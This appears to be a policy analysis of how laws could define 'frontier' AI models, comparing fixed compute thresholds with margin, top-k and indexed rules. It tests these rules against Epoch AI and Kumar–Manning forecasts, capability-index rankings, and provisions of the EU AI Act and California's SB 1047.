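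The fixed-threshold counts depend heavily on the quantities that cancel in the margin count. When Kumar and Manning changed the weights on their two growth rates, so that total compute grew about 3.7-fold or 4.9-fold a year, the median number of models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 changed from 81 to 64 or 101, respectively. A scenario in which training takes 70% to 90% of all compute gave 105. They did not report margin counts for these runs, but by the formula none of these changes should affect those counts much. The baseline forecast offers some confirmation, since the margin count barely moves when training's share of compute drops from 40% to 30% in 2027. For a drafter choosing a margin rule, the number of companies that can keep up with the leader therefore matters more than how fast compute grows.

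### The check against 2020 to 2023

Kumar and Manning also ran their method on past years and compared the results with the models that developers had actually released. For the margin of one order of magnitude, the comparison looks like this:

| Year | Actual models | Median of the runs | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 12 | 5–24 |
| 2021 | 19 | 9 | 5–34 |
| 2022 | 16 | 9 | 4–28 |
| 2023 | 11 | 9 | 5–35 |

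All four observations fall inside the intervals, as do those for the other margins and for the fixed thresholds. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence that their intervals for future years will also hold. The evidence seems weaker than that, because an interval from 5 to 34 would have contained almost any reasonable guess, and they chose the ranges for s and k by looking at data from the same years. A harder test would have withheld the data for those years from the method.

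The actual counts average about 13, close to the forecast for later years, but they nearly tripled between 2020 and 2021, then fell by two-fifths over the next two years. The agency that can complete 15 evaluations a year would have had half its capacity idle in 2020 and fallen four evaluations short in 2021. The median across the 1,000 simulated futures is flat, but the count could still swing this much in every one of them.

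A fixed threshold would still have been much worse for the agency. The number of models above 10^23 FLOP, a level near the frontier in 2020, rose from 2 to 54 over the same three years. The narrowest margin, half an order of magnitude, was the steadiest in practice, covering 3, 4, 5 and 5 models. In the ten-model example, a single large release reduced that margin's count from four to one, but nothing as disruptive happened in these four years.

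The forecast of 15 models a year depends on Kumar and Manning's judgment that the frontier will become more crowded. In the table, the median is 9 in three of the four years. For this check, they drew the leader's share evenly between 5% and 50%, which gives a median share of 27.5%, and the formula then gives about 8 models. For 2025 onwards, they switched to the distribution that favours low shares, and the median rose to around 15. Their judgment may well be right, but a legislature that used this forecast to fund an agency would be relying on it. The historical method alone would have suggested an agency about half that size.

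### Epoch's projection

Epoch AI first forecasts the compute used in the largest training run, then the sizes of other models. For the largest run, it estimates how much a developer will pay for the biggest computing cluster, how many operations each dollar will buy, and how long training will last. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then projects the total number of notable models developers will release and adjusts the historical spread of model sizes so that a chosen number of models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

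That last number is how many models a margin rule set at one order of magnitude would newly cover each year, and Epoch assumes it as an input to the projection. The table lists the assumptions for 2030, and the last row gives the resulting total.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
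| Models released in the year within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median figure of 11 continues a trend of 11% growth a year since 2010, which would double the intake about every six and a half years. Epoch considers this trend weak, so its conservative scenario uses the historical median of 3 and is the only one of the three with a constant intake. The aggressive figure of 56 more closely follows the rapid rise between 2019 and 2024. An agency with capacity for 15 evaluations would be mostly idle in the conservative scenario and would need almost four times its staff in the aggressive one.

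The two forecasts use different methods but give similar results for Epoch's median scenario. Epoch notes that all training runs in that scenario together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so s is about 20%. The formula from Kumar and Manning's assumptions then gives between 11 and 12 models, compared with Epoch's 11. For the same formula to give 56 models, the leader would have to hold only about 4% of the world's training compute, which would mean that about 25 developers could each carry out a run of that size. Epoch calls the aggressive scenario's electricity demand plausible but unlikely.

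The two forecasts for fixed thresholds are close at first and then diverge. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, and Epoch's is about 30 at the start of 2027. A year later, the forecasts are 47 and 80, respectively. Epoch's range is wide even for 2027, from about 10 models in its conservative scenario to 80 in its aggressive one, but the total passes 60 by 2030 in all three of its scenarios.

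Epoch tested a simplified version of its method more strictly than Kumar and Manning tested theirs. It fitted the method to data up to 2022, predicted how many new models would exceed each of four thresholds in 2024, and missed by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, it missed by 8.5. Errors of this size are small relative to a forecast of 235 models, but an error of 5 would be a third of the total under a margin rule that covers 15.

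### Models missing from the data

Because both forecasts use the same database, they share its gaps. Some models never become public, though Epoch thinks the largest generally do. Even then, a developer may announce a model well after training it. Other models are public but don't meet Epoch's criteria for notability. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, and only 156 of them met the criteria. Many notable models also lack a compute estimate. For 2023 the database had 70 notable base models, and Epoch could estimate the training compute of 44 of them.

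The second gap affects fixed thresholds much more than margin rules. A model near the frontier is almost certain to qualify as notable, if only because of its training cost. A model a hundred times smaller often goes unrecorded, and Epoch estimates that the true number of models two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be four or more times its projection. Kumar and Manning expect a few models above 10^28 by the end of 2028, which would put the American threshold more than two orders of magnitude below the leading model. Their forecast of 81 models above that threshold is therefore probably too low.

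Another version of the forecast, meant to correct for this, gives smaller models a larger share of the compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7. The median number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 81 to 113, and the median above the European threshold rises from 165 to 359. The paper gives no margin counts for this version, but its formula implies that models within one order of magnitude of the largest would get about 75% of the compute instead of 90%, and that their number would fall from 15 to about 12. Correcting for the missing small models therefore widens the gap between the counts under absolute thresholds and under the margin rule.

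Forecasts under both kinds of definition depend on how models built from other models are counted. Epoch counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, as one model. A law might count them as two. Epoch mentions European guidelines that treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If laboratories use more compute for later training, more of their updates will pass that test, and the supervisor's list will grow even though these forecasts count no new models. Kumar and Manning add that the duties could reach companies that modify someone else's model.

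The forecasts cover the whole world, but neither the EU nor the US would supervise a model available only in China. Kumar and Manning also doubt whether video generators count as general-purpose models under the EU Act. Excluding these models would reduce the count under a fixed threshold. Under a margin rule, the effect would depend on whether the excluded models are still used to determine the state of the art from which the margin is measured.

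### Top-k and indexed rules on the same assumptions

Neither forecast includes a top-k rule or an indexed threshold, but Kumar and Manning's median assumptions are enough for a rough estimate. Under those assumptions, about n = 15 new models a year appear in each order of magnitude below the leader, and the leader's compute grows by about g = 0.61 orders of magnitude (4.1-fold) a year.

Suppose developers release n models a year per order of magnitude of training compute near the frontier, and the frontier grows by g orders of magnitude a year. A margin of m orders of magnitude then covers n × m new models a year, each for m ÷ 2g years on average, so nm² ÷ 2g models are covered at any time. A top-k rule works like a margin that keeps adjusting so that this number equals k. Solving for m and multiplying by n gives √(2gnk) newly covered models a year, which is about 16 for a top-15 rule and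 about 13 for a top-10 rule. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* already applies a similar top-10 test, labelling a model "frontier" if it was in the top 10 by training compute when it was released.

Because of the square root, a top-k rule's intake varies less than a margin rule's. As the leader's share moves between its 5th and 95th percentiles, the margin rule's intake ranges from 6 to 34 models a year, while the top-15 rule's ranges from about 11 to 25. When many developers have models close in size to the leader's, the 15th-largest model is also closer in size to the largest, so a new model must be larger to enter the top 15.

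The number of covered models would change less smoothly under an indexed threshold with a margin of one order of magnitude and a yearly reset. Just after a reset, the threshold would cover about 12 models. Over the next twelve months about 19 more would join and none would leave, so the total would reach about 31 before the next reset brought it back to about 12. With resets every three months, the window in Kumar and Manning's illustration, the total would range only from about 12 to 16. All these figures assume that releases arrive evenly and that the leader's compute grows smoothly, which it rarely does.

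### The forecasts against recent counts

The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can be only partly checked against real models so far, because developers have published few training figures for their recent models.

Early evidence for the European threshold fits Kumar and Manning's forecast. The database had 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI has since identified 33, the newest from about the middle of 2025, and lists another 22 that it believes fall below the line but cannot rule out. Kumar and Manning's median rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, which is consistent with about 33 by the middle of the year. The public list has hardly changed since then, although companies have kept releasing models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to surpass the threshold in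 the coming months. That figure is vague, but it is in the same range as the increase of 32 in Kumar and Manning's median during 2026.

The forecasts look much worse for the count above 10^26. On Epoch's list, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates that high. Epoch labels the second estimate speculative and says the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Its research summary of September 2026 adds a third model, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 7 models by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026, with a lower bound of 12 for 2026. Epoch's median forecast was 10 by the start of 2026.

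Three is a minimum, though, because eight of the 33 models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, and newer models are missing from it. Nobody could tell from public data whether the forecast for 2026 is right or several times too high.

The largest training runs seem to have fallen behind the trend for a while. Epoch AI had calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, but Grok-3 did so only in February 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in pre-training than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when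 the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason also offered comparable gains at a much lower cost. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above that level by the end of 2026, but it counts all training compute, not just pre-training.

A pause of this kind reduces the number of newly covered models under a high fixed threshold, because fewer models reach it, but can increase the number under a margin rule. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run in September 2026. A rule that relied on public estimates, with a margin of one order of magnitude, would have kept its threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP for more than a year while other developers' clusters grew. If the leader's training compute really stayed flat for a year while total training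 compute rose 4.1-fold, the leader's share would fall from 16% to about 4%, and the formula would give about 60 newly covered models a year instead of 15. That is an extreme case, since developers might spend the extra compute on something other than more large models. A supervisor applying a margin rule would still want to know whether the leader had stopped growing or had only stopped publishing its figures.

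## What the definitions would have covered among models already released

A definition should cover the right models, and few enough of them for a supervisor to manage. One way to check whether the definitions cover the right models is to apply them to models already released and see whether the covered models were the most capable.

Epoch AI publishes a table of language models with their release dates, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and, where available, its estimates of their training compute. The classifications below are original calculations from those figures. Epoch has not published any such lists.

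### How the index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI notes that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's scale within one to three years, after which the test can no longer separate good models from better ones. The index avoids this problem by linking more than 50 benchmarks through models tested on several of them. In one edition of the data, for example, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. With enough pairs of results like this, Epoch can estimate how much harder one test is than another. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

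On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The top score rose by about 11 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, a five-point margin is a little under four months of progress.

### Coverage at four dates

The compute rules below rank only models with both a compute estimate and an index score, while the index rule ranks all models with a score. All compute figures are Epoch's estimates, and an asterisk marks those Epoch labels speculative. Each model counts once, regardless of reasoning settings or minor updates, and stays on the list even if its developer has withdrawn it.

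**31 December 2023**

| Rule | Cutoff | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | None |
| Margin of one order of magnitude | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | GPT-4, Claude 2* |
| Top-5 by compute | Fifth place | GPT-4, Claude 2*, Llama 2-70B, Mixtral 8x7B*, Yi-34B |
| Margin of five index points | 120.8 | GPT-4 |

Gaps in the list affect the ranking for 2023. Kumar and Manning's wider dataset had 11 models within one order of magnitude of that year's largest, and most of them have no index score. If Google's Gemini Ultra had been included at their figure of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have replaced GPT-4 as the reference model and pushed Claude 2 below the margin. The larger models in their dataset would probably also have taken every place in the top five except GPT-4's.

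**31 December 2024**

| Rule | Cutoff | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | None |
| Margin of one order of magnitude | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Llama 3.1-405B, Grok-2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, GPT-4, Mistral Large 2, Mistral Large, Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B, Amazon Nova Pro*, Claude 2* |
| Top-5 by compute | Fifth place | Llama 3.1-405B, Grok-2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, GPT-4, Mistral Large 2 |
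| Margin of five index points | 137.7 | o1 |

The compute margin covers 12 models here, but it misses DeepSeek-V3, released five days before the end of the year. Epoch puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the cutoff. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133, more than any of the 12 except the October update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The margin does cover Claude 2, which scored 119, because its training compute was slightly above the cutoff.

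The index margin covers only o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, because o1 was six points ahead of the next model. On 16 December, the day before o1's release, the same rule would have covered five models: o1-mini, o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

**31 August 2025**

| Rule | Cutoff | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4*, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 |
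| Margin of one order of magnitude | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Grok 4*, GPT-4.5, Grok 3, GPT-5* |
| Top-5 by compute | Fifth place | Grok 4*, GPT-4.5, Grok 3, GPT-5*, Llama 3.1-405B |
| Margin of five index points | 145.0 | GPT-5, o3-pro, o3, Grok 4, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini |

Only GPT-5 and Grok 4 are on both the compute lists and the index list. The index rule covers no Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.1 missed the cutoff by 0.7 points and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking by 0.05. Epoch's confidence interval for the Qwen model runs from about 142 to 152, so its true score could be above or below the cutoff.

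**16 September 2026**

| Rule | Cutoff | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4*, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 |
| Margin of one order of magnitude | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Grok 4*, GPT-4.5, Grok 3, GPT-5* |
| Top-5 by compute | Fifth place | Grok 4*, GPT-4.5, Grok 3, GPT-5*, Llama 3.1-405B |
| Margin of five index points | 161 | At least GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 |

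The top three scores on the last list come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the other two come from the June edition of the index. Claude Fable 5's score is exactly at the cutoff, so whether the model is covered depends on rounding.

By this date, the compute lists and the index list have no model in common. The compute lists have not changed in more than a year, and they include Llama 3.1-405B, which scores 37 points below Astra. A supervisor who relied on public compute estimates would be examining models from 2025 and earlier.

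### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Missing figures explain most of that failure, but compute can also rank models wrongly when the figures exist. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, about a sixth of its estimate of 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 138. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the new series, scored 141.

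Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to post-training, the training done after a model's large initial run. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that developers could then reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's example, a developer that once had to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training would now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

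OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore built a smaller model with more post-training.

The American threshold of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, its better successor. A margin of one order of magnitude would have covered both, although GPT-5 would have fallen below the cutoff if its true compute were a quarter lower than Epoch's speculative estimate. A margin of half an order of magnitude would have excluded GPT-5, because the cutoff would have been about 1.6 × 10^26, well above GPT-5's estimated compute.

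The ranking also depends on which compute the law counts. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A law that counted experiments might therefore have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, but it would have needed a way to assign a company's experiments to particular models.

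GPT-5 is an unusually clear case, but not the only one. Epoch observes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even though the largest models' compute grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger models but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

Compute ranks models well when the same developer built them with the same methods. The three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, rank in the same order on compute and on the index. So do xAI's Grok-2, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Compute is less reliable for comparing models from different companies, or from before and after a change in training methods, and a relative definition has to make such comparisons.

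Epoch expected compute and capability to move together again, because developers cannot keep increasing post-training so quickly once it makes up a large part of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) describes Astra as OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips. That fits the prediction, but the description comes from a software vendor and includes no FLOP figure.

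### Reasoning and distilled models

A model's ability can change a lot while its compute figure changes little. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, which raised Epoch's compute estimate by about 6%, from 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the index score by almost seven points, from 133 to 140. R1 scored two points higher than GPT-4.5 with less than 1% of GPT-4.5's compute.

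Alibaba's July 2025 update of Qwen3-235B came in two versions, one trained to reason at length before answering and one to answer directly. Epoch lists the same 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for both, but the reasoning version scored 145 on the index and the other 139. A margin of five points could therefore cover the reasoning version and leave out the other, while a compute rule would treat them alike.

It is hard to decide which training compute to count for a distilled model. DeepSeek also released a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama that it had trained on R1's outputs. Epoch gives no compute figure for this model, and a regulator could defend several. Counting only the extra training would give a small figure. Including Llama's original training would raise it to around 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and including R1's training as well would raise it to slightly more than 10^25, enough to pass the European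 threshold.

Epoch AI also raises the question of whether a model's training compute should include the compute used to train the large model that wrote its synthetic data. Including it would make it easier to identify small models that got their abilities from larger ones in a ranking by compute. But it would also count the same training run again for every model trained on the larger model's outputs, and a company that bought data from several suppliers might not know how much compute to include.

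### Missing compute figures

Epoch's capabilities table has no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark or Grok 4.20, all 2026 models whose developers keep the weights private. Its estimates for that year are for models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24 FLOP) and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24 FLOP). Outsiders can often estimate compute for such models from their size and the amount of training data.

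Developers were already leaving training compute undisclosed when Epoch AI began tracking large models in April 2024. Epoch could confirm that 81 models had used more than 10^23 FLOP, listed another 86 that might have, and asked developers to report their figures. Since then, missing data has become most serious for the highest-ranked models, where the data matter most for a relative rule.

Partial information is more useful under an absolute threshold than under a margin rule. If Zeeb is right that Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is about right, then Astra used more than 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP and the American threshold covers it. That lower bound isn't enough to determine which other models a margin rule would cover. GPT-5 would still be within one order of magnitude of Astra if Astra used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but not if it used 10^27.

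Epoch's published estimates differ from one another. Its capabilities table puts Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, just behind GPT-4.5, while its list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, which would place it ahead. The list also includes a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which has no figure in the capabilities table. Adding Opus 4 to the August 2025 calculation would raise the number of models covered from three to four under the absolute threshold and from four to five under the margin rule, and would push Llama 3.1-405B out of the top five.

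Some compute estimates cannot be used to test whether compute predicts capability. Epoch AI, for example, inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus partly from its benchmark scores, so ranking the model by that estimate partly ranks it by its test results.

A supervisor could solve much of this by requiring every developer that might have a model near the cutoff to report its training compute in confidence, using one accounting method for post-training, distillation and synthetic data. Voluntary transparency and outside research are unlikely to replace mandatory reporting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Those estimates could support a ranking of companies, but not of their models.

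### Turnover at the top

On the index, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders after GPT-4 up to June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, o1's, was 98 days.

The next table adds how long some models stayed among the five highest scorers, calculated from the scores in Epoch's June 2026 data.

| Model | Released | Days in the lead | Days in the top five |
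|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 | 464 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 | 175 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 55 | 216 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 56 | 84 |

Claude Opus 4.5 entered the top five in fifth place and dropped out when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day. A supervisor applying a top-5 rule would have been less than a third of the way through a two-month evaluation when the rule stopped covering the model. The rule would need to let the evaluation continue, and the supervisor would then have more than five models to handle.

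Some of this turnover is noise, because Epoch treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, took the lead from GPT-5 by half a point. Scores also change when Epoch adds benchmarks and recalculates the index. GPT-5 nano scores 138.8 in one edition and 140.9 in another. A law could require a minimum gap before the leader changes, which would lengthen several leads and make the margin steadier.

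The compute ranking appears to change much less often. Among models with public compute estimates, the lead has changed five times since GPT-4, most recently when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. There may have been later changes that we can't see because some models have no public estimate.

Companies hold the lead for longer than individual models do. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leading models, often replacing one of its own. The leading company changed eight times between GPT-4's release and June 2026, not counting 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that beat the previous leader.

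### Variants, families and developers

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, and o3-pro, an enhanced version of o3, in June. At the end of June they held the top three places on the index, with scores of 148 for o3-pro, 147 for o3 and 146.5 for o4-mini. A top-3 rule would have covered only these three closely related OpenAI models. If the rule had counted only each developer's highest-scoring model, it would have covered o3-pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

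A year later the ranking was just as crowded. The table shows what a top-5 list would have contained on 30 June 2026 under different ways of counting.

| What takes a place | Top five on the index | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 |
| Each numbered release | GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 |
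| Each generation | GPT-5, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3, Muse Spark | 4 |
| Each developer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 5 |

Grouping the standard and Pro versions makes little difference, because both companies release a model with a new version number every month or two. Grouping whole generations brings in Google and Meta, but "GPT-5" then includes every model from the August 2025 original to GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 11 points higher. A supervisor could hardly rely on one evaluation for all of them. Version numbers are also a marketing decision, so a developer could split one family into two by changing a name.

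The count is further complicated when a developer sells the same underlying model under two names, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for approved customers. Both products would have the same figure in a compute ranking. Giving them separate places would displace another company's model without adding a new one to the frontier. If they share a place, the supervisor still has two sets of safeguards to test, and the version with fewer restrictions may be the more dangerous. It would make sense to give the underlying model one place and require a safeguard evaluation for each product.

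Under a margin rule, one company's variants do not displace other companies' models, but they still add to the workload. OpenAI had made five of the seven models within five index points of GPT-5 in August 2025. Counting developers instead of models would have reduced the total to three: OpenAI, xAI and Google.

### A research definition used as law

Epoch AI used a top-k rule in a study of how long training runs last. It defined frontier language models as those among the five largest by compute at release. Across the 38 such models released after 2020 whose training time it could estimate, it found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year.

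The definition suits that purpose. The researchers wanted to estimate a trend, so they could leave out models with missing data, and an error about one model would barely change the result. They could also report a range, here 1.3 to 1.5. If Epoch later revises its estimate for Grok 3, it can rerun the analysis.

A supervisor cannot leave out a model just because its developer has disclosed nothing, and a company is either subject to the duties or not. If a revised estimate moved a model from sixth place to fifth a year after its release, the law would need a rule on whether its developer had been in breach since then.

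## Relative definitions in laws, bills and executive orders

Governments have written about "the most advanced models" since 2023 but have rarely defined the phrase by a ranking or a measured margin. Someone else usually has to decide which models it refers to and how close to them another model must come.

### "Exceed" and "match or exceed"

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. They defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The British government used a very similar definition for the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November, except that it covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

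Under the Forum's wording, a model has to be more capable than every earlier model to qualify. If a competitor in the ten-model example finished a model with exactly Model A's abilities, it would qualify under the British wording but not under the Forum's, even though it could do as much good or harm as Model A.

The Forum's definition also works only if someone applies it once, at release, because a new leader becomes one of the existing models as soon as it is out and cannot exceed itself. The British definition only requires a model to match the leader, so it covers the leading model for as long as it leads.

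On Epoch's capabilities index, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. A law that used "exceed" would have covered about seven new models a year, half of what the imaginary agency could evaluate. How many more "match" would add depends on the margin allowed, which neither definition specifies. Requiring equal scores would add almost none, but with a margin of five points, six other models matched GPT-5 in August 2025. A supervisor could also decide that two models match when the difference between their scores is too small for the tests to measure reliably. Epoch's confidence interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking reached 152, above GPT-5's score of 150, so that model might have qualified as well.

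A second ambiguous word in the British definition is "today's", since it compares models with "today's" most advanced ones. If "today" means November 2023, the reference model is GPT-4, which dozens of models have since surpassed. If it means the day on which someone applies the definition, GPT-4 stopped being a reference model long ago. This hardly mattered, because neither definition imposed any duties. The Forum used its definition to decide which companies could join, and the government used its own to decide what the summit would discuss. The Forum has since moved to the version that compares a model with those in wide use for at least 12 months.

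### The EU's relative concept and its fixed number

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Maldonado cites the article as proof that a statute can use a definition tied to the moving frontier. In practice, though, a developer who wants to know whether the Act's strictest duties apply will first check the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

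Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Passing this threshold is therefore evidence of how the model compares with others, and the developer can contest it. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

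The EU in effect combines an absolute threshold with a relative defence. The Act treats systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot pose it. Maldonado accordingly describes the developer's rebuttal as a demonstration that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B shows how far the compute threshold can diverge from the concept of "the most advanced models". Its training compute is almost four times the threshold and was the largest in Epoch's table at the end of 2024. By September 2026, the model was 37 index points behind GPT-6 Astra. A company that released a model with the same compute and score today would have a good argument that the model falls well short of the most advanced.

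It is less clear how an older model stops being classified as having systemic risk. The developer argues against the classification when it notifies the Commission, and the model may well have been near the frontier then. Article 52 also allows reassessment from six months after the decision, but only for models that the Commission itself designated. Article 3(64) gives no date for the comparison with the most advanced models. One could read it to mean that a model loses its high-impact capabilities once the leading models are far more capable, but a careful company would be unlikely to stop its risk assessments based on that reading alone.

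The relative concept can also apply to models below the European compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that passing the threshold is sufficient for coverage but not necessary. The Commission can designate a smaller model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider seven criteria in an annex, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. DeepSeek-R1 would have been an obvious candidate in early 2025, because it took about a third of the threshold compute to train and scored within three points of o1, the leader at the time. But not all the criteria measure closeness to the frontier, since a model can have a great many users and be two years behind.

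Under Article 51(3), the Commission may amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The reasons the article mentions for an amendment include more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise the threshold, and algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it.

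The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 in its July 2025 guidelines, and Maldonado still gives that figure in 2026. The guidelines also settled when a modified model counts as a new one, but this affects the number of models counted, not the threshold. The largest known training run has grown to about 50 times the threshold. The presumption that most developers rely on has not kept up with the concept in Article 3(64), which has moved with the frontier since the Act came into force.

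### California's reference to 2024

SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024, used a different kind of comparison. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, reproduced in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well on the usual benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".

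This definition is relative to a fixed point in the past. The standard stays the same as the frontier advances, and the compute needed to meet it falls as training methods improve. The clause resembles the falling threshold that Anderljung and colleagues proposed a year earlier. The drafters of the clause wanted to keep the law from becoming obsolete. Under it, the number of covered models would have grown faster than under the 10^26 threshold alone.

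The clause also had a problem that nobody could have known about in May. No model is known to have passed 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their planned models with one that did not exist. They could have roughly estimated its performance. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, outscored GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index, although GPT-4.5 used nearly four times 10^26 operations. A 10^26 model built with 2024 methods therefore seems very unlikely to have outperformed R1, so R1 would probably have been covered despite using less than 4% of 10^26 operations. By August 2025, GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its series, would very likely have been covered too.

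The developer would also have had to apply the test to its own model. The clause depended on what one could reasonably expect from a given amount of compute, so the developer would have had to judge this before training and defend its judgment later if the regulator disagreed.

Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the comparison with 2024. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the earlier clause added models because it was an alternative to the compute threshold, while the cost test could only remove them because it was an extra condition.

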